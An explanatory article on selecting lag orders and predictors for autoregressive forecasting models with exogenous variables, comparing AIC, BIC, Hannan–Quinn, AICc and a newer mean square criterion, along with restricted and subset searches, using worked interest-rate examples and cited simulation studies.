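# Choosing lags and predictors in autoregressive forecasting models: AIC and BIC versus the lasso

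## What is an AR-X model, and what has to be chosen?

An autoregressive model with exogenous variables, or AR-X model, is a linear regression that forecasts a time series from its own past values and the past values of other series. An economist might use one to forecast next quarter's interest rate from recent interest rates, inflation and output growth. Nicholson, Matteson and Bien note in *VARX-L* (2015) that models of this family are also used in marketing, political science and real estate, sometimes under the older names "transfer function" or "distributed lag" model.

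The hard part of specifying an AR-X model is deciding how many past values to include, and of which series. Forecasters once did this largely by eye, from diagnostic plots, but many now use an algorithm. One common approach fits a set of candidate models and keeps the one with the lowest AIC or BIC, which add a penalty for every coefficient to a measure of how badly the model fits. The main alternative is the lasso, which estimates all the coefficients at once under a penalty that sets some of them to exactly zero.

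### The model as a regression

A lag is the value of a series a given number of periods earlier, so in quarterly data lag 4 of inflation is inflation a year ago. Write $y_t$ for the target series at time $t$, and $x_{1,t}, \dots, x_{k,t}$ for $k$ other series. The AR-X(p, s) model is

$$y_t = \nu + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \phi_j\, y_{t-j} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{s} \theta_{\ell j}\, x_{\ell,t-j} + u_t$$

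Here $p$ is the largest lag of the target, $s$ is the largest lag of the other series, $\nu$ is an intercept, and the $\phi$s and $\theta$s are coefficients to estimate. The error $u_t$ is whatever part of $y_t$ the past values cannot predict, and it has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. (Notation varies: in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (2023), the second number in ARX(p, q) counts exogenous regressors and has nothing to do with lag length.)

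For example, an AR-X model could forecast the US federal funds rate, the overnight interest rate that the Federal Reserve steers. Nicholson and Yan (2020), in *An Improved Online Penalty Parameter Selection Procedure*, use this rate as their illustration, with consumer prices and GDP growth as possible predictors. Adding the unemployment rate gives three predictors, so $k = 3$. Nicholson and Yan suggest choosing the largest lags based on the frequency of the data, with 4 for quarterly data and 12 for monthly data, which is one year in both cases. With quarterly data, $p = s = 4$.

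To get from the equation to an ordinary regression, give each quarter a row in a table. The row for the first quarter of 2019 has the rate in that quarter on the left. On the right are the four quarterly rates of 2018, then the four inflation figures of 2018, the four growth figures and the four unemployment figures. That makes 16 columns, and in general there are $N = p + ks$ of them. Each column is a candidate feature: one lag of one series that could enter the model. (The intercept would be a further column. Subtracting each series' mean beforehand removes the need for it, and $N$ leaves it out.)

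The first four quarters have no complete row, because the data don't go back far enough to fill in their lags. A record of 84 quarters therefore gives $T = 80$ usable observations. Models with different lag lengths can also end up with different samples unless they all drop the same early observations. OTexts' *Lagged predictors* does this with 40 months of insurance data, dropping the first three months from every model, including those that didn't need to.

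Now suppose that the rate really follows a much smaller model:

$$y_t = \nu + \phi_1\, y_{t-1} + \phi_4\, y_{t-4} + \theta_{12}\, x_{1,t-2} + u_t$$

In this invented example, the interest rate depends on its own value last quarter, its own value a year ago, and inflation two quarters ago, but not on growth or unemployment. The forecaster has a table with 16 columns and doesn't know which three matter. Each column can be included or left out, so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible models. This is a small problem by current standards. Ten exogenous series with twelve monthly lags each, plus twelve lags of the target itself, make 132 columns.

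An AR-X model differs from an ordinary regression because the lags of $y$ contain earlier errors, and some values of the $\phi$s would make the series drift or explode. Forecasters usually want a stationary series, one whose mean is constant and whose covariances depend only on how far apart two observations are. They often difference the data first to bring it closer to stationarity.

### What "exogenous" means, and which values the forecaster has

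Nicholson and Yan call a series exogenous if it helps forecast the target and the model has no equation for it. Inflation can therefore be exogenous in a model of the Federal Reserve's rate, even though the rate affects inflation. This effect matters little for forecasting, as long as past inflation helps predict the future rate. A vector autoregression instead gives every series its own equation. Nicholson and colleagues use a mixture, in which some series have equations and others, such as world oil prices in a model of a small open economy, do not.

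The forecaster also needs to have the model's inputs when making the forecast. The sums in the AR-X equation start at lag 1, so a forecast one quarter ahead uses only past values, though some may not be published yet. If the model includes own lag 1, a forecast of $y_{T+2}$, two quarters ahead, requires $y_{T+1}$, which hasn't been observed yet. Forecasters usually substitute their forecast of $y_{T+1}$, which Giles (2013) calls dynamic forecasting. In Giles's example with consumption data, this gave larger percentage errors on average than using the actual lagged values.

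The exogenous series are harder to forecast, because the model has no equation for them. Giles warns that predicting them can itself be a major source of error. The lags in the model determine how much of this predicting the forecaster has to do. The three-feature model uses inflation at lag 2, so a forecast two quarters ahead needs only today's inflation. The full 16-feature model also needs next quarter's inflation, growth and unemployment. Choosing fewer recent lags can therefore spare the forecaster some guesswork, apart from any statistical benefit.

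Some predictors have values available for the forecast period. In the OTexts example, an insurer's monthly quotations depend on its television advertising in the current month and the month before. The company plans its own advertising, so the forecast assumes a budget of 8 units a month. Forecasting software also makes this distinction. In *Unified Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting*, Dai, Bader and Gysi (2026) separate "past covariates", observed up to the moment of the forecast, from "future covariates", known to the end of the forecast period. In the solar power examples in *LightGTS-Cov* (2026), on-site sensors provide only past sunlight and temperature, while weather forecasts cover the days ahead.

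A weather forecast is itself a prediction, and feeding predictions into a model adds no new data about the target. In one experiment in *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (2026), a pretrained model predicts the predictor, then treats that prediction as known and forecasts the target again from the same history.

This distinction also matters when reading forecast comparisons, because a test that uses the actual later values of the predictors (Giles's "ex post" forecasting) is easier than forecasting in real time.

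### Why a better fit can mean a worse forecast

Least squares is the standard way to estimate the coefficients. It chooses the values that minimise the sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the difference between the actual $y_t$ and the regression's fitted value. Dividing the minimised sum by $T$ gives the residual variance, $\hat\sigma^2$.

Adding a column can never raise the residual variance, because the larger model can always reproduce the smaller one by giving the new column a coefficient of zero. The variance nearly always falls a little, even if the new column is pure noise, because noise will match some of the errors by chance. Once there are as many columns as rows, the fit is perfect, whatever the columns contain. Choosing by residual variance alone would therefore favor the 16-feature model over the true three-feature model essentially every time.

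Forecasts are a different matter. The usual yardstick is the mean squared forecast error, or MSFE, which averages the squared errors over $H$ periods that played no part in estimation:

$$\text{MSFE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T}^{T+H-1}\left(y_{t+1} - \hat y_{t+1}\right)^2$$

Each forecast $\hat y_{t+1}$ may use only data up to time $t$. Papers often report a method's mean squared forecast error (MSFE) as a ratio to that of a reference method, so 0.90 means the MSFE is 10% lower.

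A forecast can miss for several reasons. *Prediction of long memory processes on same-realisation* (2007) separates them for a pure autoregression: there is the new error, which nobody can forecast, the error from using too few lags, and the error from having to estimate the coefficients. The same split works for an AR-X model. With $m$ features in the model, and in large samples, the expected MSFE one step ahead is roughly

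$$\sigma^2 \;+\; \text{(cost of omitted features)} \;+\; \frac{m\,\sigma^2}{T}$$

The middle term is the bias, which shrinks as the model grows. The last term is the variance, which grows with every added feature, useful or not.

In the interest rate example with $T = 80$, the true model and the full model both contain the three features that matter, so neither has error from omitted features. The true model's expected MSFE is about $1.04\sigma^2$ and the full model's is $1.20\sigma^2$, about 16% higher. The full model still fits the estimation data better. The expected residual variance there is roughly $\sigma^2(1 - m/T)$, which is $0.96\sigma^2$ for the true model and $0.80\sigma^2$ for the full one. The 13 irrelevant features lower the expected residual variance by about as much as they raise the expected MSFE.

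These figures are probably optimistic. They are exact for an ordinary regression if the predictor values at forecast time repeat those in the sample. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) proves that new predictor values never reduce the expected error of least squares. With time series, the forecaster also estimates the model on the same history that the forecast continues. *Order selection for same-realization predictions in autoregressive processes* warns against assuming without proof that results for independent data carry over to this case.

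The calculations also assume that somebody fixed the features before looking at the data. Searching the data for features makes the problem worse, because the best-fitting model is likely to be one whose features happened to match the errors unusually well. Hansen (2010), *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models*, calls this the "winner's curse" and derives the joint distribution of a model's fit on the estimation data and on fresh data.

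A regression chosen from many candidate lags can appear to fit well even when its predictors are unrelated to the target. The Free Range Stats blog post *Simulations to explore excessive lagged X variables in time series modelling* (2017) simulated three unrelated series of 110 observations and treated one as the target. Lags up to 20 of all three series, plus current values of the two predictors, made 62 candidate features. Differencing and lagging left 89 rows. Features were then removed one at a time, by a rule close to the usual 5% significance test, until 13 were left. Eight of the 13 belonged to the two irrelevant series, and the regression had an R-squared (the share of the target's variance that the fit accounts for) of 0.76.

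Some of that 0.76 is real, because the target's own lags do help predict it. But a reader of the output would conclude that one unrelated series affects the target after 17 periods and the other after 16. The resulting forecasts dropped sharply, though nothing in the process that generated the data would cause a drop. This is a clear example of overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its sample. It is only one simulated dataset, with no later values of the target to score against, so it doesn't show how much worse the forecasts were on average.

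The smallest model is not necessarily the best. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) note that more complex models fit a given dataset better but *tend* to do worse on new data. If own lag 4 has a large coefficient, leaving it out raises the expected squared forecast error by far more than the $\sigma^2/T$ added by estimating it.

Dropping a feature with coefficient $\theta$ adds about $\theta^2 v$ to the expected squared forecast error, where $v$ is the part of that feature's variance that the other columns can't account for. Keeping the feature adds about $\sigma^2/T$, because its coefficient has to be estimated. If $v$ and $\sigma^2$ are both 1 and $T = 80$, dropping the feature improves the forecast whenever $\theta$ is smaller than about 0.11 in size. So a forecaster can do better by leaving out a feature that truly belongs in the model.

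### Reachable models, score and estimator

Any procedure for picking features has a set of models it can reach, a score that ranks them, and a way of estimating the coefficients. It helps to consider these separately, because AIC and BIC procedures usually differ from lasso procedures in all three.

A typical AIC or BIC search considers only models that contain every lag of the target series up to some order and every lag of the exogenous variables up to one shared order. It ranks them by fit plus a penalty for each coefficient, and estimates the coefficients by ordinary least squares. The lasso can drop any individual lag. Forecasters usually set the strength of its penalty by how well it forecasts a stretch of past data. The lasso also deliberately shrinks its coefficients, so they are generally smaller than the least squares ones. Peterson and Cavanaugh (2022) note in *Fast, effective,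 and coherent time series modeling using the sparsity-ranked lasso* that an information criterion chooses among models already fitted, whereas the lasso selects predictors and estimates their coefficients in one step.

These choices can be made separately. A forecaster could run BIC over all 65,536 subsets of the 16 columns, use BIC to set the lasso's penalty, or use the lasso to pick the columns and then re-estimate their coefficients by least squares. Econometricians also study the choices separately. Diebold (2017), in *on inefficiency of pseudo out of sample*, discusses work by Hirano and Wright that compares several schemes for choosing a model and estimating its parameters.

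This matters when a paper reports that the lasso beat BIC. In the interest rate example, the usual BIC search can't select the true model, because that model includes own lags 1 and 4 but not 2 and 3. The lasso could win there even if its score were no better and its shrinkage didn't help. If BIC searches all 65,536 subsets, any remaining gap must come from the score or the shrinkage.

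## How do AIC and BIC choose among models?

Residual variance alone always favors the largest model, so an information criterion adds a charge for every coefficient. For a model with $m$ features and $T$ observations, the two most common criteria are

$$\text{AIC} = \log\hat\sigma^2 + \frac{2m}{T} \qquad\qquad \text{BIC} = \log\hat\sigma^2 + \frac{m\log T}{T}$$

AIC and BIC each choose the model with the lowest score. A score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other models. Because the logarithm is natural, a gap of 0.01 between two scores is equivalent to a difference of about 1% in residual variance.

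Many software packages multiply AIC and BIC by $T$ or count the intercept and error variance as extra parameters. This changes the values but not the ranking, as long as every candidate has the same $T$. Some papers also reverse the sign. *Recent advances in statistical methodology applied to the Hjort liver index* (2026) defines AIC as twice the log-likelihood minus twice the number of parameters, so a higher score is better. The likelihood is the probability density that a model gives to the observed data. With normal errors, its logarithm is $-\tfrac{T}{2}\log\hat\sigma^2$ plus a constant, which is why the residual variance appears in both formulas.

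### Where the 2 in AIC comes from

The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike published AIC in 1974. Akaike's target was the loss a fitted model would suffer on new data from the same process. The measure of loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the distance from the true probability distribution to the model's. With normal errors, and leaving out terms that are the same for every model, the loss per observation is

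$$\log\hat\sigma^2 + \frac{\text{mean squared error on new data}}{\hat\sigma^2}$$

On the estimation data the fraction would be exactly 1, because $\hat\sigma^2$ *is* the mean squared error there. On new data it is larger. For a model that contains every feature that matters, dividing the expected MSFE by the expected residual variance gives

$$\frac{1 + m/T}{1 - m/T} \approx 1 + \frac{2m}{T}$$

Dropping the 1, which is the same for every model, gives AIC. Half of the penalty corrects for the fit looking better than it is, and the other half accounts for the extra forecast error from estimating the coefficients.

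In the interest rate example with $\sigma^2 = 1$, putting the expected residual variances from the previous section into the formula gives an AIC of 0.037 for the true model and 0.177 for the full one. Exponentiating these gives 1.04 and 1.19, almost exactly the expected MSFEs of 1.04 and 1.20. So AIC is roughly an estimate of the log of the MSFE, computed without holding back any data.

### Where the log T in BIC comes from

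Unlike AIC, BIC is designed to choose the candidate model that is most probably the true one, given the data. In *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, Schwarz (1978) gave each model a prior probability and, within each model, spread prior probability over the possible coefficient values. Under Bayes' rule, a model's score is then its average likelihood over all those values, rather than its likelihood at the best-fitting ones.

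The averaging is where the penalty comes from. As $T$ grows, the data pin down each coefficient more tightly, and the range of values that fit nearly as well as the best one narrows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The prior stays as wide as it was. So each extra coefficient multiplies the average likelihood by something proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, which subtracts $\tfrac12\log T$ from its logarithm. Schwarz proved that

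$$\log(\text{average likelihood}) = \log(\text{maximum likelihood}) - \tfrac{m}{2}\log T + \text{a bounded remainder}$$

Multiplying by $-2/T$ and discarding the remainder gives BIC. The choice of prior affects only the remainder, so a forecaster can use BIC without specifying a prior. But the remainder may not be small in a short sample, and Schwarz's proof covers only independent observations, whereas lagged values of a series are not independent.

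Schwarz pointed out that BIC favors small models more than AIC does once there are 8 or more observations, because its penalty per coefficient, $\log T$, then exceeds AIC's penalty of 2. The ratio of the two penalties grows slowly, from 2.2 at $T = 80$ to 2.8 at $T = 250$.

Schwarz also argued that AIC cannot be optimal in large samples under the assumptions behind BIC. One of those assumptions is that the true model is among the candidates, which a forecaster might well doubt for a series like the federal funds rate. AIC and BIC select different orders in *Recent advances in statistical methodology applied to the Hjort liver index*, which considers autoregressions of order 0 to 5 for a record of cod livers that starts in 1859.

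### Hannan–Quinn and AICc

Hannan and Quinn (1979) proposed a charge that falls between the other two in samples of ordinary size:

$$\text{HQ} = \log\hat\sigma^2 + \frac{2m\log\log T}{T}$$

Hannan and Quinn's argument concerns the partial autocorrelation at lag $j$, which is the correlation between $y_t$ and $y_{t-j}$ after accounting for the lags in between. For a useless lag, the true value is zero but the sample estimate never quite is. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the size of the estimate keeps returning to about $\sqrt{2\log\log T/T}$ as data accumulate, and eventually stops going beyond it. Adding a lag with partial autocorrelation $r$ multiplies the residual variance by $1 - r^2$, so a useless lag can reduce the log residual variance by at most about $2\log\log T/T$ once $T$ is large. A penalty per lag above that level will eventually keep useless lags out for good, which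 is the condition that Mikusheva (2007) gives in lecture notes for an MIT course on time series. According to their abstract, Hannan and Quinn's procedure underestimates the order less than others with the same guarantee.

AICc fixes a problem with AIC in small samples. The approximation in Akaike's derivation is fine when $m$ is a small fraction of $T$ and poor otherwise. At $m/T = 0.5$ the exact ratio is 3 and the approximation gives 2. Hurvich and Tsai replaced it in 1989 with an exact calculation for normal errors. On the same scale as the other criteria,

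$$\text{AICc} = \log\hat\sigma^2 + \frac{2(m+2)}{T-m-3}$$

where $m + 2$ counts the features, the intercept and the error variance. Soch (2022), in *Corrected Akaike information criterion*, writes the same thing as a correction to AIC. With $K$ parameters in total, it adds $(2K^2 + 2K)/(T - K - 1)$ to the version of AIC that is multiplied by $T$.

The denominator makes a big difference because, as $m$ approaches $T$, the log of the residual variance falls without limit, but AIC's penalty can never exceed 2. AICc's penalty grows without limit.

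AIC can choose too many lags when a series is short. DelSole and Tippett (2021), in *Correcting the corrected AIC*, reran an example from Hurvich and Tsai, simulating 10,000 series of 23 observations from an autoregression with two lags (coefficients 0.99 and −0.8) and scoring every order from 0 to 19. AIC was lowest at the true order in only 24% of the series, and at order 19 in 43%. AICc, which corrects AIC for small samples, was lowest at the true order in 88%.

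A rough calculation shows why AIC and AICc choose differently. A model with 19 lags and an intercept has only three fewer coefficients than observations, so its residual variance is around 0.13, and the log of that variance is about −2.0. AIC adds a penalty of 1.65 for the 19 lags, giving a total of −0.39. This is lower than the true two-lag model's 0.03, so AIC prefers the larger model. AICc prefers the true model because its penalty is 42 for 19 lags and only 0.44 for two.

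Fitting 19 lags to 23 observations is unreasonable, but the AICc correction also matters in milder cases. With 80 quarters, the 13 irrelevant features in the interest rate example add 0.33 to the penalty under AIC and 0.46 under AICc.

AICc is not exact for forecasting because its derivation assumes that the predictors take the same values in the new data as in the old. DelSole and Tippett derive a variant, AICr, that drops this assumption and has a somewhat larger penalty. In their autoregressive example, AICr chose the correct model 92% of the time. They caution that neither AICc nor AICr is exactly unbiased for autoregressions, and that nobody knows the exact small-sample formula for those models.

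### Fitting and scoring, step by step

Nicholson and Yan describe the standard way to apply these scores to an AR-X model:

1. Choose the largest lags to consider, $p$ and $s$, and build the table of lagged values.
2. For every pair of orders $\tilde p$ from 0 to $p$ and $\tilde s$ from 0 to $s$, run a least squares regression on own lags 1 to $\tilde p$ and lags 1 to $\tilde s$ of *every* exogenous series.
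3. Score each regression, with $m = \tilde p + k\tilde s$.
4. Keep the pair with the lowest score and forecast with its least squares coefficients.

In this common-lag search, all the exogenous series share one lag order. With $p = s = 4$, it fits 25 of the 65,536 possible models in the interest rate example.

The scores are often close together. *Vector Autoregression (VAR) of Longitudinal Sleep and Self-report Mood Data* (2025) prints them for a vector autoregression of daily sleep and mood, in which all the series share one lag order. The first few rows are:

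| Lag order | AIC | HQ | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.688 | 1.695 | 1.708 |
| 1 | −0.025 | **0.020** | **0.094** |
| 2 | **−0.035** | 0.046 | 0.183 |
| 3 | −0.034 | 0.085 | 0.283 |

Going from no lags to one lag lowers every score by more than 1.6. AIC falls by only about 0.01 from one lag to two and hardly changes from two to three, so it favors two lags only very weakly. HQ and BIC are lowest at one lag. The researchers chose two lags based on prior knowledge about how sleep precedes changes in mood.

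### Why every model needs the same observations

AIC and BIC scores are not comparable across models if a model with fewer lags is fitted to the extra rows available to it.

With 84 quarters of data, a one-lag model can use 83 rows and a four-lag model only 80. Suppose the errors have variance 1, except in the three extra quarters at the start, a turbulent period when they were 3 in size. The one-lag model's residual variance is then $(80 + 3\times 9)/83 = 1.29$, and its AIC is 0.28. The four-lag model isn't fitted to those quarters, so even if its extra lags are worthless, its residual variance is about 1 and its AIC is 0.10. Its AIC is lower because its sample leaves out the turbulent quarters. The fix is to fit every model to the last 80 quarters during the search. The forecaster can then re-estimate the chosen model on all the rows it can use.

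In *A Note on the Selection of Time Series Models*, Ng and Perron (2005) found in simulations that the lag orders selected by AIC and BIC are sensitive to whether every model is fitted to the same sample, and concluded that a valid comparison requires a fixed sample. They also examined whether to adjust the residual variance for degrees of freedom by dividing the sum of squares by $T - m$ instead of $T$. This adjustment raises the log variance by about $m/T$, which effectively increases AIC's penalty from 2 per coefficient to about 3. Two programs that both report "AIC" can therefore select different models from the same data.

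### What it takes to add a lag

Suppose there are $T = 250$ observations, roughly 21 years of monthly data. Adding a feature lowers the score only if the log of the residual variance falls by more than the charge. If the charge per coefficient is $c$, then adding $d$ coefficients at once requires a cut in the residual variance of at least $1 - e^{-cd}$. One more own lag adds one coefficient. One more lag of the exogenous variables adds $k$ of them, because the search gives the lag to every series. With $k = 10$:

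| | Charge per coefficient | Cut needed for one more own lag | Cut needed for one more shared exogenous lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 0.0080 | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| HQ | 0.0137 | 1.4% | 12.8% |
| BIC | 0.0221 | 2.2% | 19.8% |

Under AICc, the improvement in fit required to add a feature depends on how many features the model already has. With 16 features, the required improvement is 0.9% for an own lag and 9.3% for a shared one.

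For comparison, a useless feature cuts the residual variance by about $1/T$, or 0.4%, on average. The cut varies from sample to sample. According to Mikusheva's notes, $T$ times the fall in log variance follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with as many degrees of freedom as there are useless coefficients. Adding one useless own lag therefore lowers AIC about 16% of the time, HQ about 6% and BIC about 2%. So for a single lag, BIC at this sample size is a bit stricter than the usual 5% significance test, and AIC is a lot looser.

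When ten useless coefficients are added to a model together, AIC selects the larger model only about 3% of the time, and BIC almost never does. The chance improvements in fit average out across the ten coefficients, while the penalty increases by the full amount for each one.

Requiring all series to share the same lags can also exclude useful ones. Suppose lag 3 of one exogenous series would cut the residual variance by 5%, and lag 3 of the other nine is useless. On its own, the useful lag would easily exceed every threshold in the table. In a common-lag search, it is added together with the other nine, which cut the variance by about 3.6% by chance, for a total cut of 8.4%. That is just enough for AIC to include the lag, but far too little for BIC. AIC rates the models with and without the lag as nearly equal, which is about right, because estimating ten coefficients raises the MSFE by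 about 4%, so adding the lag for all ten series improves the forecast by only around 1%.

### A recent alternative: the mean square information criterion

Hellstern and Shojaie (2025), in *Order Selection in Vector Autoregression by Mean Square Information Criterion*, tried to improve on all of these scores for vector autoregressions of $d$ series, where a single order $p$ applies to every series. AIC, BIC and HQ use the log determinant of the matrix of residual variances and covariances. The mean square information criterion (MIC) instead uses the sum of the residual variances, without a logarithm, and makes no assumption about the distribution of the errors.

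With ideal rather than estimated coefficients, the expected squared error falls with each added lag until the order reaches the true one, then stays flat. Adding any small enough positive penalty per lag therefore puts the minimum at the true order. To set the penalty, Hellstern and Shojaie measure how much the fit improves from extra lags that should have no predictive value. They fit one model at the largest order under consideration, $p_{\max}$, and another at twice that order, and take the average improvement per lag. They multiply this average by $\sqrt{T/(d^2\log T)}$, because without some scaling the two models would have the same penalized error.

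For a single series, a useless lag reduces the residual variance by about $\sigma^2/T$ on average, so MIC's penalty per lag is roughly 2.7% of the residual variance when $T = 250$, slightly larger than BIC's. At $T = 5{,}000$, MIC's penalty is almost three times as large as BIC's (0.49% against 0.17%).

Hellstern and Shojaie simulated one series with two lags, two series with two lags, and five and ten series with three lags, setting many coefficients to zero in the larger systems. The errors were independent normal, correlated normal, or drawn from a mixture of five normal distributions, and sample sizes ran from 250 to 5,000. For each setting, they generated 250 datasets, scored orders 0 to 10, and counted how often each criterion selected the true order.

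MIC did best when there were many series with independent errors. BIC and HQ did slightly better in small samples with few series. When the errors were correlated, all three older criteria did better than MIC in small samples, because they use the determinant, which accounts for the correlations that MIC's sum of variances ignores.

The single-series case shows why choosing lags is hard in small samples. Its second lag has a coefficient of 0.1 and cuts the residual variance by just 1%. BIC requires a larger cut than that to add a lag until $T$ is about 650, and MIC does until about 1,400. A 1% cut is already enough for AIC at 250, but AIC also selects useless lags, and its accuracy in this case stopped improving at around 60% however long the series got.

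MIC most clearly beat AIC, BIC and HQ in a test where the average level of three series jumped every tenth of the sample, although none of the candidate models allows for jumps. The other three criteria never found the true order of two at $T = 5{,}000$, and MIC found it more often as the sample size grew. It's not obvious that this makes MIC better for forecasting. When the level of a series moves around, extra lags help a model track it, so a longer model may forecast better even if the true order is two.

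Hellstern and Shojaie also compared forecasts on real data. They chose the order on the first 80% of each dataset and forecast the rest one day ahead, re-estimating the coefficients as they went. They squared the errors and scaled them by each series' variance over the forecast period.

| Data | | AIC | BIC | HQ | MIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock variances, 16 series | Order | 7 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
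| | Error | 0.485 | 0.504 | 0.487 | 0.491 |
| Stock variances, 7 series | Order | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| | Error | 0.493 | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| COVID-19 in New York City | Order | 30 | 24 | 30 | 8 |
| | Error | 1.334 | 1.301 | 1.334 | 1.036 |

The choice of criterion barely mattered on the stock data, where orders from 2 to 9 gave errors within 4% of each other. On daily changes in COVID-19 deaths, cases and hospitalizations, MIC's error was 20% to 22% lower than the others'. But a constant forecast equal to the average daily change would score about 1 with this scaling, so the MIC model did slightly worse than a constant and the other three did much worse. The comparison is stronger evidence that long lags hurt accuracy badly here than that eight lags is a good choice.

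Hellstern and Shojaie also fit each order on all the rows available to it, so the sample differs across orders. This probably matters little with over a thousand days of data, though the models with the most lags are fit without the first weeks of the pandemic.

Hellstern released an R package for the method, *micvar* (2025), in December 2025. It can't directly replace AIC or BIC in an AR-X search because MIC penalizes a single lag order, and an AR-X model has two. Someone would first have to decide how heavily to penalize a lag shared by ten exogenous series relative to one more lag of the target.

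## Which models does an AIC or BIC search leave out?

A common-lag search can't skip a lag or give one exogenous series more lags than another. In the interest rate example, the smallest common-lag model that contains the three useful features (own lags 1 and 4, and lag 2 of inflation) has own order 4 and exogenous order 2. Seven of its $4 + 3 \times 2 = 10$ features are useless. With 80 observations, its expected MSFE is about $1.13\sigma^2$, 8% above the true model's.

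The search is restricted this way partly because recent values usually predict the next one better than distant values do, so including lag 3 without lags 1 and 2 looks odd. MathWorks' *Time Series Regression IX* describes including a predictor's whole history, from one period back to $p$ periods back, as a common approach. The restriction also makes the search very short.

### Counting the models

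A common-lag search fits $(p+1)(s+1)$ models. If each exogenous series can have its own lag order, there are $(p+1)(s+1)^k$ models. If each lag can be included or excluded separately, there are $2^{p+ks}$.

| Models allowed | Quarterly: $p=s=4$, $k=3$ | Monthly: $p=s=12$, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| One shared exogenous order | 25 | 169 |
| A separate order for each series | 625 | about 1.8 trillion |
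| Any subset of the features | 65,536 | about $5 \times 10^{39}$ |

A computer that fits a million regressions a second would fit all 65,536 quarterly subsets in under a tenth of a second. In the monthly case, it would need about three weeks for the separate orders and around $10^{26}$ years for the subsets. So the restriction is a convenience in the quarterly case, but the monthly case requires a method other than fitting every subset.

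### What the restriction costs

A search that adds lags in order is worst at picking up seasonal lags. If a monthly series depends on last month and on the same month a year ago, the search has to add lags 2 to 11 to reach lag 12. With $T = 250$, BIC would include lag 12 by itself if it cut the residual variance by at least 2.2%, but lags 2 to 12 together have to cut it by at least 22%.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the quarterly example. Own lag 4 cuts the residual variance by 10%, well above the 5.3% that BIC requires for one feature at $T = 80$. But BIC requires a 15% cut to add lags 2 to 4 together, and the useless lags 2 and 3 contribute only about 2.5% by chance. BIC therefore stops at lag 1, although including all three lags would lower the expected MSFE by about 7%.

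The shared order makes it even harder for the search to include a series that matters at only one lag. Including lag 2 of inflation adds six features, and BIC accepts them only if inflation at lag 2 cuts the variance by about 23% on its own. The search also can't drop unemployment and keep inflation, because the shared order includes either all the exogenous series or none.

Nicholson and Yan cite *The Recursive Fitting of Subset VARX Models* (Penm, Penm and Terrell, 1993) as evidence that exogenous series rarely share a lag order in real data. Nicholson and colleagues add that forecasters generally expect some coefficients to be zero in models with exogenous variables.

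AIC and BIC can score any subset, so these omissions come from the search. The documentation of statsmodels, a Python statistics package, gives an example using sunspot data. With BIC and a maximum of 13 lags, the default search selects lags 1 to 9. When the search covers all combinations of lags, BIC selects only lags 1, 2 and 9 from the same data. The default search included the other six lags only because it couldn't skip them.

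The documentation says the full search isn't practical beyond 15 or perhaps 20 lags. For models with exogenous series, statsmodels by default allows a separate order for each series, as in the middle row of the table.

### Choosing the orders one series at a time

Allowing a separate lag order for each variable would reduce the best reachable model in the interest rate example to six features, four own lags and two lags of inflation. Three of the six would still be useless, but the expected MSFE would fall to $1.08\sigma^2$.

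In 1979, the econometrician Cheng Hsiao proposed a way to find a separate order for each series with little computation. The forecaster first uses a criterion to choose the target's own order, ignoring the other series. The forecaster then adds the other series one at a time, choosing each one's order the same way while holding the earlier orders fixed. Going through the series once takes 143 regressions in the monthly example, instead of 1.8 trillion. But each choice depends on the earlier ones, so a series that enters early can pick up lags that stand in for a series the forecaster hasn't tried yet.

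Vlachos and Kugiumtzis (2013), in *Backward-in-Time Selection of the Order of Dynamic Regression Prediction Model*, let the series compete at every step. Their procedure uses BIC and works like this:

1. Start with order zero for every series, including the target.
2. Raise each series' order by one, separately, and score each of the resulting models.
3. Keep the model with the lowest BIC if it beats the current one, and go back to step 2.
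4. If none does, try raising each order by two, then three, up to the maximum lag.

Step 4 helps when a series matters at lag 2 but not at lag 1. The procedure still can't skip a lag within a series, so own lags 2 and 3 stay in the interest rate model.

Vlachos and Kugiumtzis compared this with three other searches. One tried every combination of orders, one gave all the series the same order, and the last chose each series' order by regressing the target on that series alone. In simulations on 162 randomly generated equations with two series each, the last search was by far the worst, because it ignores the overlap between series.

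In the shortest series, which had 100 observations with 75 used for estimation, the most restrictive search did best. It used a single common order and gave better forecasts than the full search, which tries every combination. Vlachos and Kugiumtzis attribute this to BIC dropping features that would have helped. With 400 observations, the full search was best and the backward-in-time search came second.

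These systems had only two series, so a common order wasted few coefficients. The result was very different when Vlachos and Kugiumtzis forecast daily returns of 23 national stock markets. They estimated each model on about a year of data and tested it on the next year, scaling the squared errors so that a forecast equal to the test period's average would have an error of 1. The error was 0.904 for the backward-in-time search, 0.922 for orders chosen in isolation, and 1.002 for the common order.

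The common-order search had selected zero lags every time. One shared lag adds 23 coefficients to each market's equation, and with 260 observations BIC requires a cut in variance of nearly 40% to justify that. No lag of daily stock returns comes close. (Trying every combination wasn't feasible with this many series.)

### Searching over individual lags

A search can find the true three-feature model only if it can leave out individual lags. Penm and Terrell (1982), in *On the Recursive Fitting of Subset Autoregressions*, reduced the computation this takes for vector autoregressions by building each model from smaller ones already fitted. Their recursion fits all models with one lag, then all those with two, and so on up to the maximum, and finds the best-fitting model of each size. Penm, Penm and Terrell later extended the approach to models with exogenous series and used a criterion to choose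 among the results.

Reusing earlier fits means each model takes little computation, but the number of subsets still doubles with each extra candidate. If each of twelve lags is included or excluded for all series at once, there are only 4,096 subsets. The 132 separate features in the monthly example have 2^132 subsets, which is too many to fit.

Forward stepwise selection fits only some of the possible subsets of features. It starts with no features, adds the one that most reduces the residual variance, then adds the best second feature given the first, and so on. The forecaster can use AIC or BIC to choose when to stop. Even adding all 132 features takes fewer than 9,000 regressions.

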